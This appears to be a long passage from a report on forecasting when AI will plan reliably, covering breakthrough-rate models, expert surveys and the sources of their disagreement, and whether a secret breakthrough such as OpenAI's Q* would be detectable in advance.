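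The rate may also be changing. Fortune (2026) reported in July on a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The conjecture implies that if a polynomial map's Jacobian determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, the map never sends two points to the same place. In Alpöge's example, the determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends three different points to the same place. Scientific American describes language models working on problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They mostly helped by searching the literature, but in at least two cases a model produced an original, valid proof of an unsolved problem with little human input.

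A few problems solved with AI's help are too few to establish a new rate of solving problems, but they are a reason to doubt a rate measured over centuries when only people did the work. The same doubt applies to research on planning if AI also speeds up that work.

### When effort grows and ideas build on one another

A constant rate seems to assume constant effort, but AI research has grown greatly. Suppose that the chance of a breakthrough in a given year is proportional to the research done that year, and that research grows by 11% a year, roughly the growth in AI papers over the two decades before Davidson wrote. A median wait of 10 years at constant effort then falls to 7, and the 90th percentile falls from 33 years to 14.

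That calculation assumes that the thousandth researcher contributes as much as the tenth. Davidson instead assumed diminishing returns, with the same chance of success for every 1% added to the total research ever done. If research effort grows exponentially at a steady rate, the chance per year is still constant, as in the simple model. But the estimate rises if AI research grows faster than research in the fields used to set that chance, and Davidson thought it did. Counting research effort instead of years raised his central estimate for AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%. Counting the computing power used for the largest AI system raised it to 15%.

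Effort can also shrink. Developers are spending on existing methods, and a lab that puts all its money into larger LLMs may do little to find the idea LeCun thinks is missing.

Finding one idea also changes the odds of finding the next. If the first of three ideas has a median wait of five years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the median for all three is 11 years instead of 19. If each later one takes twice as long, perhaps because researchers solve the easy problems first, the median is 43 years. Davidson's models with several ideas assume no such links, an assumption he called fairly unrealistic.

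He did find that adding steps changed his forecasts less than one might expect. He simulated a project with several steps in sequence, adjusted to have the same chance of success over the first century as the single-step model. After about 50 years, its annual chance of success was within a factor of two of the single-step model's. They were this close because the simulated forecaster doesn't know how many steps remain, and there may be only one. Someone with good reason to think three ideas are still missing should forecast a longer wait than the multi-step model gives.

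### Is there such a thing as one breakthrough?

All these models treat the breakthrough as an event with a date, but it may be a name people give afterwards to a long series of small improvements. A sudden jump in performance would suggest a single event, and researchers have looked for such jumps in the history of technology.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) examined 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the strength of explosives. It measured jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a record of 600 units had been rising by two units a year and an invention took it to 800 five years later, that would be 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. Only ten events clearly produced jumps of more than a century. One was nuclear weapons, which brought about 7,000 years of progress in explosive energy per weight.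 On average, each trend had one such jump every thousand years. This rate is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

Important new ideas are more common than sudden large jumps in performance. AI Impacts found that AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was less than ten years ahead of the earlier trend, though it is often called a breakthrough. The same was true of every advance in computer chess between 1984 and 2018. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, points out that a new technology often changes the pace of progress more than the level of performance. After physicists found a new family of superconductors in 1986, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.4.

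Some jumps also occur because the measure has a threshold. Aeroplanes improved gradually from 1903, but they did not affect the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until 1919, when one flew the whole way at about four times the speed of the best liner. Planning has similar thresholds, because small gains in accuracy per step can suddenly make a long plan feasible.

Those who expect one decisive idea sometimes argue that intelligence is fundamentally simple. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives some of their reasons, including that evolution found intelligence fairly quickly and that the thinking needed for Go might cover many other tasks. It replies that people have invented many simple things, few of which caused jumps in progress. The history of planning supports this reply. Search is simple and powerful, but for decades it was of little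 use where nobody could write down the rules.

The reasoning models of 2024 are a good test because they are the closest planning has recently come to a breakthrough. On PlanBench's disguised block-stacking tasks, o1-preview raised the best score from under 5% to 52.8%. GPT-4 came out 18 months before o1-preview, so the earlier pace was at most about three percentage points a year. At that rate, the extra 48 points would have taken about 15 years. That is a moderate jump by AI Impacts' standard, though 18 months is too short to establish a trend.

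If METR's time horizons had doubled every 196 days from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes, they would have reached two hours in December 2025. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 got there in April 2025, only about eight months early. The 196-day figure is based partly on reasoning models, which makes o3's lead look smaller, but no plausible correction would lengthen it to 15 years. As with the superconductors, the clearer change was in the pace. METR's horizons have doubled about twice as fast from 2024 onwards.

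OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, combined existing ideas. In 2017, Geist was already describing reinforcement learning as a breakthrough, and researchers were prompting LLMs to reason step by step before o1-preview was released. OpenAI developed the model in private, so outsiders know the release date but not when somebody saw how to combine these ideas. Much of the progress also came after the release, since o1-preview still failed most of PlanBench's larger block-stacking tasks.

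The objection is therefore about half right. Training LLMs to reason was a distinct change of method with a large immediate effect on some tests, and a forecaster in 2022 could sensibly have treated it as a single event with some chance of happening each year. But the capability was still incomplete after the method arrived, so a forecast for the missing idea should also include time to develop it once it is found.

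If a capability depends on many small steps and no large one, the forecast range can be narrow. Thirty steps in sequence, with a combined median of 10 years, have a 10th percentile of 8 years and a 90th of 12.5, because fast and slow steps tend to offset each other. Progress would then look much like a trend, and extrapolation would be the better forecasting method. But the range is this narrow only if the forecaster knows how many steps there are and how long each takes on average. If the average step might take either four months or eight, the median could be 10 years or 20.

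## Reading expert forecasts and finding why they disagree

Forecasters have to judge how long a trend will last or, if an idea is missing, how hard it will be to find. Experts should be better than most people at both, and thousands of them have given dates. Most of those dates are for AI that matches people at nearly everything, and few are for planning. But a machine that did every task as well as people would also plan as well as people, so a consistent forecaster must expect human-level planning no later than human-level performance at everything.

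### What the big surveys asked

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. One question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gave a 10% probability by 2027 and 50% by 2047.

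Like a group's median, this average doesn't show how far the researchers disagreed.

The team also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 50% year was 2116, 69 years later than for every task. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be close to doing every occupation. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap. The order of the questions may have contributed, because respondents first had to estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted, say that the second question also requires economic deployment. That is a mistake, since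 the question included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the 50% year moved to 2042 for all tasks and to 2098 for all occupations. About 10% of the invited researchers replied, and the analysis included 1,580 of them. Staff of the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew its list from. The answers are nearly two years old and came only three months after o1-preview was released.

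The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has newer answers, given in April and May 2026 by a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. To count as AGI, a system must outdo a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

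Without the condition, the experts' median date is later. The overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 80% of 62.5% is 50%. The experts gave a conditional chance of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the unconditional median is roughly 2057.

On Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, the median dates in late July 2026 were much earlier: August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for a stricter version that includes a test of robotics. But *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that the definition contains nothing about pursuing a goal over a long period. A system could meet it and still be unable to run a project, so these dates don't limit when AI will plan reliably. 80,000 Hours also warns that Metaculus seems to attract people with an unusual interest in AI. When 33 superforecasters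 considered the same definition in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, their median estimate was a 25% chance that AI would meet it by 2048.

### Forecasts closer to planning

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel about METR's time horizons, which are more relevant to planning than AGI is. The median expert expected an AI model to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030. The median was 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among a sample of the general public.

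These answers imply a sharp slowdown. When the survey began, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. That is 1.2 doublings in about eight months, or one every seven months. Getting from 3.4 hours to eight takes another 1.2 doublings, for which the experts allowed at least three years, or about two and a half years per doubling. They may have expected progress to stall, and they may also have answered each question separately without checking that their answers were consistent. The medians of separate questions don't necessarily imply a plausible rate of progress, so a forecaster who wants to know the expected pace should ask for it directly.

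The AI Futures Project, a group known for early dates, forecasts an event in between, the arrival of an "automated coder". Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as an AI that the leading AI company would keep for coding even if that meant firing its human software engineers. The group's original model used METR's time horizons to estimate when this would happen. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a further update from November. According to that update's title, the "intelligence explosion" (AI research that speeds itself up) looks likely to happen in 2027 after all.

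Carlsmith's forecast has the definition closest to planning, but it dates from 2021, more than three years before the first reasoning models. He gave a 65% chance that by 2070 it would be possible and affordable to build systems that combine agentic planning with strategic awareness and outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as research or political strategy. If the chance of this happening were the same every year, his forecast would imply a median date of 2053.

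| Who answered | When | Event | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | The same for every occupation | 2116 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | The same for every occupation | 2098 |
| Panel experts | Spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
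| Panel superforecasters | Spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | General AI, including a robotics test | 2032 |
| Panel experts | Spring 2026 | Eight-hour software tasks at 80% success | 2030 |
| Panel superforecasters | Spring 2026 | Eight-hour software tasks at 80% success | 2028 |

### What individual researchers think about planning

LeCun, who doubts that LLMs can get a proper world model from text, has since left Meta to start a company that builds world models. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is closer to the optimists. At Davos in January 2026 he put the chance of AGI by the end of the decade at about 50%, but thought it might take one or two more breakthroughs. He counted planning and reasoning among the weak points of current AI, along with long-term memory and the ability to keep learning.

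Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that it would take about ten years to build agents that could work like an employee. His reasons had less to do with planning than with other weaknesses. Agents could not remember what someone had told them the week before, and they were poor at using a computer.

Kambhampati and other researchers tested o1-preview. Despite its gains, they recommended pairing such a model with an external checker, because only the checker can guarantee that an accepted plan is valid. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of LLMs, also wants hybrids that combine neural networks with symbolic methods such as search. He regarded Apple's puzzle results as a severe blow to LLMs.

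Mike Lewis worked at Meta on Cicero, a 2022 program that played the negotiation game Diplomacy by combining a language model with a separate planning program. He summed up expert opinion by saying, "People disagree on this."

The experts disagree less than they seem to. If a hybrid of an LLM and a classical planner counts, reliable planning already exists for any task with a formal description, because the classical planner can do the search. Kambhampati and Corrêa could accept all of each other's results and still disagree about whether to attribute the planning to the LLM alone. LeCun's objection would still apply, because nobody has a checker for plans in an unfamiliar kitchen.

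### How much of the spread is disagreement

Two forecasts can look far apart when both forecasters are merely unsure. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) separates this uncertainty from disagreement between experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Across all questions, roughly half of the total variation came from each expert's own uncertainty, and the rest came from differences between experts.

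By a standard identity, the total variance of a group's forecasts is the average variance within each person's forecast plus the variance of their central estimates. Suppose one expert expects an event in 10 years and another in 20, and each forecast has a standard deviation of 5 years. The variance within each forecast is 5², or 25. The central estimates are each 5 years from their mean of 15, so the variance between them is also 25. If the experts talked until they agreed on a central estimate of 15 years, the total variance would fall from 50 to 25, and the standard deviation would fall by less than a third, from 7.1 years to 5.

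### Different events and different wording

The choice of event to forecast has the largest measured effect on the dates experts give. The panel's experts put AGI 20 years after eight-hour software tasks, and AI Impacts' respondents put two nearly identical events 56 to 69 years apart. One person's dates can also depend on the event. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and even odds that it will take more than ten years after that before AI actually does half of them. Asked when AI will do office work, he could answer 2034 or the mid-2040s.

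The wording of a question changes forecasts even when the event stays the same. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the years in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half for the chance within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. They assigned the versions at random, so the two halves should have held the same views. The first group put the 50% point for machines outperforming humans at every task at 17 years away, and the second put it at 34. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports a similar gap for the 2022 survey, of 29 years against 46. The 17-year effect of wording in 2023 was larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys that made the news.

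Nobody has shown which version is more accurate. A list that ends at 50 years may make a long wait seem normal, while asking for the year when the chance reaches 90% presupposes that the event will eventually happen. Asking each person both questions would at least expose the contradiction in their answers, which they could then resolve.

Readers can also misunderstand the question that experts answered. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reported that experts gave the technology leaders' scenario of rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance. The experts had instead estimated what share of their panel would say in 2030 that the world most closely resembled the rapid scenario. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, and so gives rapid progress zero probability, would still answer 25% if they expected a quarter of the panel to call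 it rapid. The blogger titotal explained the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the institute corrected the wording in its report and in *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel.

### Whether an idea is missing, and how many

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had written papers on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% think AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% think current methods are enough, and 26.2% think they might be. The answer depends on the target, since 69.6% think superintelligence needs a breakthrough, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*.

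Some researchers who see a missing idea still expect AGI within five years or think it already exists. In the same poll, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. These groups make up 68 of the 103 researchers, and 54 of the 103 saw a need for a breakthrough, so at least 19 people must have held both views. They apparently think that an idea is missing and that somebody will find it soon, or may already have found it. The poll is small and its respondents chose to take part, so the percentages are a poor guide to the field, though the overlap does exist among these 103 people.

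A forecaster therefore has to ask whether any ideas are missing and, if so, how many. Hassabis's "one or two" missing ideas would lead to a very different date than a list of three that researchers can only find one after another.

People can even agree on the order of events and still disagree about the dates. The interviewees in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) largely agreed that AI would first help with programming, then take over parts of research projects, and finally run complete research cycles. They differed widely on when this would happen and how fast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar pattern for specialised fields such as science, where experts expect AI to improve by 2028–2030 but disagree about how much and how soon.

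### Past cases, private results and incentives

An expert who has no model of the missing steps has to reason from past events. Alexander, who is unusually open about this, takes his early dates from METR's trend and his dates after 2045 partly from a general sense that dramatic predictions tend to fail. The choice of past events can change a forecast greatly. For example, starting the count of failures at MuZero instead of STRIPS roughly quadruples the probability of a breakthrough by 2036 under Laplace's rule.

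Some experts have also seen evidence that others have not. For example, the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic is clear only when the data include unreleased models, so an academic who relied on public models could reasonably have concluded that nothing had changed. This may partly explain why company heads give early dates. Gizmodo quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as expecting AGI "probably" before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as expecting AI in 2026 or 2027 that is better than almost all humans at almost everything.

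But company heads also gain from being believed, since early dates attract investors and staff. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes *The Economist*'s remark that some of the grandest claims may be made "with at least one eye on marketing". Either access to unreleased models or these incentives could lead a company head to give an early date, so we can't tell from the dates alone which is responsible. Outside evaluators who have seen the same models and own no shares would be more reliable sources.

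Sceptics have interests too. LeCun's new company depends on world models being what current AI lacks, and a professor who has published a dozen papers on the failures of LLMs would be embarrassed if the models suddenly succeeded. Commercial interests don't always produce early dates, either. Marc Benioff, whose company Salesforce sells AI agents, called the excitement about AGI "hypnosis", according to Gizmodo. There is less evidence that incentives shift forecasts than that the choice of event and the wording of the question do. Surveys have measured how many years those two shift the dates.

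### Questions to put to two experts

Someone comparing two experts' conflicting dates can ask both the same questions, starting with those that are easiest to answer and most likely to resolve the disagreement.

1. What exactly would have to happen? The answer should name the type of task, its length, the permitted tools, the cost and the judge.
2. At what success rate?
3. In which years does your probability reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and what is your probability for 2030, 2040 and 2060? How likely is "never"?
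4. Could current methods do it, given more computing power and training?
5. If so, which trend are you extending, how fast is it and what would stop it? If not, how many ideas are missing, and can researchers look for them at the same time?
6. Which past case are you reasoning from, and why that one?
7. What have you seen that the other expert has not?
8. What would you gain or lose if people believed your date?

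The third question asks for the same forecast in two ways because wording can change an expert's answers. If the two sets of answers conflict, the expert should reconcile them before anyone compares them with someone else's. The question about incentives comes last because a motive can't show that a forecast is wrong. It follows the question about private evidence because a motive only helps readers decide how much weight to give a claim that nobody outside the company can check.

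### One disagreement worked through

Suppose two invented experts, Maria and Tomas, disagree about when AI will plan reliably. Maria says by June 2027, and Tomas says by October 2034. Their forecasts are 88 months apart, and each thinks the other is being silly.

Asking the first two questions shows that Maria is forecasting when AI will succeed half the time at METR-style software tasks that take a person a month, while Tomas is forecasting when it will succeed 99% of the time at a month of a company's own work. Both extend trends in time horizons, but Maria assumes that horizons double every four months and Tomas every seven. For METR's tasks, both start from Mythos Preview's horizons in May 2026, which were 16 hours at 50% and 3.1 hours at 80%. For a company's own work, both start from Naam's 16 minutes at 80%, treated here as the figure for October 2026. Converting an 80% horizon to a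 99% horizon assumes a constant risk of failure throughout the task.

| What they forecast | Maria | Tomas | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each expert's own event and success rate | June 2027 | October 2034 | 88 months |
| Each expert's own event, both at 80% | April 2028 | March 2032 | 47 months |
| METR-style tasks, both at 80% | April 2028 | September 2029 | 17 months |
| A company's own work, both at 99% | May 2031 | October 2034 | 41 months |

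Fixing the success rate at 80% removes 41 months of the gap, and fixing the type of work removes another 30, so four-fifths of the gap came from different meanings of "plan reliably". If the forecasters settle on Tomas's event instead, as in the last row, only about half of the gap disappears.

The remaining gap between Maria's and Tomas's forecasts grows with the number of doublings needed, because each doubling takes three months longer on Tomas's assumption. METR-style tasks at 80% are 5.75 doublings away, so the forecasts differ by 17 months. A company's own work at 99% is 13.8 doublings away, so they differ by 41 months. Two people who disagree modestly about speed will therefore seem to agree about easy events and to be far apart on hard ones.

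Forecasters can test their remaining disagreement about how fast the time horizon doubles. A horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, while one that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold. METR's confidence intervals for the best models often span a factor of about two in each direction, so one year of data might not show which rate is right. Two years should be enough, if METR has tasks long enough to measure the result.

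Maria and Tomas were easy to reconcile because both believed in a trend. Suppose Tomas had instead said that month-long projects need an idea nobody has had yet, with a median wait of ten years. His date for METR-style tasks at 80% success would then be late 2036 at the earliest, and he and Maria would still be more than eight years apart after agreeing on every definition. Real groups also disagree when the event is precisely defined. The Forecasting Research Institute specified the task length, the benchmark and the success rate, and the public's median was still seven years later than the experts'. Sarma and colleagues also conclude that definitions explain only some of the disagreement. They write that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

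### Is the rest about AI or about technology in general?

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) offers an explanation for the remaining disagreement. It argues that prominent debates about the future of AI are mainly about how technology changes over time, and much less about the technology itself. Its example is a long dispute between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Kurzweil grants that each technology levels off, but believes that a new one always takes over, so progress as a whole stays exponential. Modis expects the whole curve to level off too. Both have studied much the same history, and no fact about present-day AI would settle their dispute, which by Kurzweil's account is only over how long the levelling off will take.

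The surveys give this view some support. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date in AI Impacts' surveys for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier. But the dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or translating speech, moved only one year earlier on average. If researchers based their general forecasts on technical expectations about particular tasks, the general dates should not have moved so much more than the task dates. The shift looks more like a change in their sense of how fast AI is progressing. In all three rounds up to 2023, researchers who took their first degree in Asia also expected machines to overtake people significantly sooner than those who took theirs in North America, and no obvious technical disagreement explains the difference.

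However, Fisher and Severini are writing about whether AGI will transform society, and they accept that scientific debates about the limits of current methods are highly technical. Planning belongs largely to those debates. Tests overturned the view that LLMs could not solve formally described planning tasks, without anyone having to change their philosophy of history. Maria and Tomas's disagreement is also about a measurable number.

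Their argument applies better when the event is broader and the date more distant. Predicting whether horizons will double every four months or every seven over the next year takes knowledge of AI systems. But predicting whether they will still be doubling in 2035, or whether researchers will find LeCun's missing idea within ten years, depends more on knowing how often past trends have lasted and how often researchers have found what they were looking for. An expert on neural networks has no special knowledge of that history, so a historian of technology might be the better person to ask.

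## Judging whether a breakthrough would be visible in advance

A historian of technology can say how often researchers have found missing ideas, but not whether someone found one last month and kept it secret. Many people who follow AI doubt that such a discovery could stay secret, because so few people could make it that word would get out. Since they have heard nothing, they conclude that reliable planning must still be some way off.

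### The argument from a small community

The reasoning has four premises:

1. Only a few groups could make the breakthrough.
2. Their members publish, talk, change jobs or release products, so news escapes.
3. Outsiders would recognise the news for what it was.
4. It would reach them early enough to matter.

Warning time is the interval between the first sign an outsider could recognise and the arrival of the capability. How much is enough depends on who needs it. Three weeks may be plenty for an investor who wants to sell shares, but a university needs years to redesign a degree.

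LeCun has come close to making this argument in public. In a March 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he said human-level AI is "not going to be an event". He expects gradual progress on several abilities, including planning, followed by a long effort to make them work together. He thinks any breakthrough will spread very quickly, because engineers will work to copy anything they know to be possible and staff take what they know from one company to the next. He also said outsiders would be able to follow his own laboratory's progress towards planning, since it published its research.

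His example was AlphaGo, which he said others had reproduced within three months without detailed information. But DeepMind kept AlphaGo's October 2015 win over the European Go champion, Fan Hui, secret until January 2016, when it published the method in *Nature*. The program beat Lee Sedol six weeks later. Even with the paper to work from, other developers took most of a year to produce comparable programs, such as Tencent's Fine Art.

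LeCun's argument is mainly about what happens after a success becomes known. In response to people who fear a single runaway machine, he argued that rapid copying makes it hard for one company to stay far ahead. That copying gives outsiders no warning of the original success.

### Which community would have to be watched

Few researchers call their subject automated planning. Their main conference, the International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling (ICAPS), usually draws a few hundred people. Someone who read its papers every year would miss little of the field's published work, although planning papers also appear at the general AI conferences AAAI and IJCAI. NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, draws more than 10,000 people. Judging by the response rate, AI Impacts must have invited roughly 16,000 recent authors to its latest survey.

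The reasoning models came from OpenAI, a company that trains language models, and they improved planning as a by-product of learning to solve problems in general. A forecaster watching only ICAPS would have missed them, so forecasters also have to watch the developers of the most capable models. Training such a model costs so much that there are only about ten of these developers, mostly in the United States and China.

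The number of groups to watch depends on how much computing power the missing idea requires. If it only works in a very large model, the ten companies are probably enough. But LeCun told listeners considering a PhD that they could do useful work on planning with a learned world model without enormous computing power. If he is right, the idea could come from any of several hundred university groups. Most would be eager to publish it, but the paper might go unnoticed among thousands of others.

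### Ten months of Q*

OpenAI's first reasoning model is the best test of the argument, because outsiders heard about a breakthrough in planning, or something close to one, before they could use the model.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) cited two unnamed people who said that staff had written to the board about a discovery that could threaten humanity. According to Fortune (2023), OpenAI acknowledged a project called Q* in an internal email after Reuters contacted the company. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. Buck and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, treat Q* as an early form of o1 and put the period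 of secrecy at ten months.

So the news leaked well before the product came out. But it leaked during the most public crisis in the company's history, when reporters were calling everyone they knew there. Research that succeeds at a quieter time may take longer to leak.

It was hard for readers to tell whether the system Reuters described was a minor result or a threat to humanity. Reuters said it could do mathematics at the level of grade-school pupils, but GPT-4 could already solve most problems of that kind.

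Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI's Q* project* made a good attempt to work out what Q* was using only public evidence. In 2021, OpenAI published a method in which one model writes 100 solutions to a maths problem and a second model picks the best. In May 2023, it described a model, trained on human ratings of 800,000 steps, that checked every step of a solution. The same month, researchers at Princeton and DeepMind published Tree of Thoughts, which lets a language model explore several lines of reasoning and abandon the bad ones. OpenAI had also just hired Noam Brown, who had built programs that played poker and Diplomacy and who said he wanted to make their methods general. The article guessed from these clues that Q* combined a language model with AlphaGo-style search, and ideally with reinforcement learning. LeCun, who knew Brown from Meta, wrote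 that Q* was probably OpenAI's attempt at planning.

The guess was partly right. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, described large-scale reinforcement learning that taught the model to reason in steps. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted at the time that OpenAI had published little about the training, so it is hard to say whether o1 also searched as AlphaGo did.

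Other readers concluded far too much. The forum post *Possible OpenAI’s Q\* breakthrough and DeepMind’s AlphaGo-type systems plus LLMs* quotes a claim that OpenAI had "likely solved planning" for small models. Ten months later, o1-preview solved fewer than a quarter of PlanBench's larger block-stacking tasks. So a careful reader could tell almost a year ahead what kind of system was coming, but couldn't reliably tell how well it would plan.

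After the release, events went much as LeCun had predicted. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, along with a description of its training. Competitors took about four months to publicly match work that OpenAI had kept secret for at least ten months. Buck and Anders also report hearsay that OpenAI had wrongly assumed other companies already knew the method.

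### What insiders know that others don't

GPT-4 leaked less than Q* did. Buck and Anders report that OpenAI finished pretraining it, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, about seven months before its release in March 2023. The public could talk to it for the last five weeks of that time because Microsoft had built it into its Bing search engine in February, but Microsoft confirmed this only on the day OpenAI announced the model. Plenty of users noticed that the new Bing was unusually capable, and some guessed why, but they couldn't tell from using it which model it was.

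Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood, has tried to estimate how useful inside information is. He thinks he would be indifferent between a job at a leading AI company, with everything its staff get to know, and a crystal ball that shows what he would otherwise learn about 2.5 months from now. Company staff he asked gave similar answers. He is unsure of the figure and would like someone to do a proper survey.

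The figure is lower than the delays for GPT-4 and o1 partly because Buck Shlegeris and Anders believe that competition now forces companies to release models soon after finishing them. It also covers everything useful for making AI safe, including how companies train models to behave well, which the two consider the most valuable thing insiders know. A forecaster who cares about one planning breakthrough would learn nothing about it from inside access in most months, but in the month that mattered they might gain ten months of foresight, as with o1. Shlegeris is an outsider, but he talks to company researchers all the time and hears their gossip, so the figure for a newspaper reader must be higher.

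Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, gives a somewhat longer estimate. In the project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he guesses that a new capability typically exists for three to nine months before it is announced.

Researchers often change companies, which should shorten these delays for their new employers but not for the public. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes the leading companies as one tightly connected ecosystem that hires from the same small pool. In 2026, Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left it for Anthropic. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, and Apple is suing it for allegedly drawing confidential information out of job candidates. Outsiders can see only the hiring itself. LeCun could tell from Brown's move to OpenAI what the company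 was attempting, but not whether the attempt had worked.

The lag between closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download and study, gives a rough limit on how long a method stays exclusive once a product uses it. In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, compared with about a year in its 2024 estimate. Buck and Anders warn that such figures make open models look closer than they are, because their developers probably trained them partly on the output of closed ones. A company can use this method to copy what a rival's model does and still be further behind in understanding how to build one.

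A company can tell the public what a model can do without releasing it. In spring 2026, Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos about a month after its staff began using the model, but did not release it to the public. Outsiders therefore knew roughly what Mythos could do, but they had much less evidence about the pace of progress inside the company. METR reported the acceleration at Anthropic 13 months after it began. Some of that delay was unavoidable, because it takes time to distinguish a faster trend from a lucky month. But outsiders also needed METR's access to unreleased models to see the change.

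### Two older secrets

Nuclear physics in the late 1930s was a small field in which news spread quickly. After two chemists in Berlin reported in January 1939 that they had split uranium, laboratories in several countries repeated the experiment within weeks, and physicists published about a hundred papers on fission within a year. In 1940, American physicists agreed to withhold papers that might help Germany build a bomb.

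In 1940, Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, and a colleague discovered that uranium sometimes splits by itself, and they published the result in an American journal. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, Flyorov went to a university library in Voronezh to see how other scientists had responded. He found no response, and nothing new on fission from any of the leading researchers. He concluded that their work had become secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. Soviet spies had already obtained British plans by then, so his letter was not the only warning.

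Flyorov took two years to notice, and he detected the effort to build a bomb before it had succeeded. The first nuclear reactor did not run until December 1942, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945. He had more than three years of warning because building the weapon required enormous factories.

His inference also depended on physicists having published freely until 1940. If a company has never described its training methods, its silence about the latest one reveals nothing. As AI laboratories publish less for ordinary commercial reasons, a secret breakthrough becomes harder to detect from missing papers.

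The British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ kept its discovery of public-key cryptography secret without leaving a gap that outsiders could notice. Public-key cryptography lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key, which most cryptographers had assumed to be necessary. James Ellis, who worked for GCHQ, showed around 1970 that it was possible in principle, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. Researchers at Stanford published the general idea in 1976, and three researchers at MIT published a method equivalent to Cocks's the following year. GCHQ did not admit until 1997 that it had been first.

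Between 1973 and 1976, anyone who concluded from cryptographers' silence that no such method existed was wrong. LeCun said in the same interview that government and military organisations are far behind industry in AI, so he would probably not expect an organisation like GCHQ to solve planning first. He may well be right about AI, but in 1975 cryptographers outside government could have said something similar about their own field. The method stayed secret because very few people knew it, and because it needed no factory and fitted on a sheet of paper.

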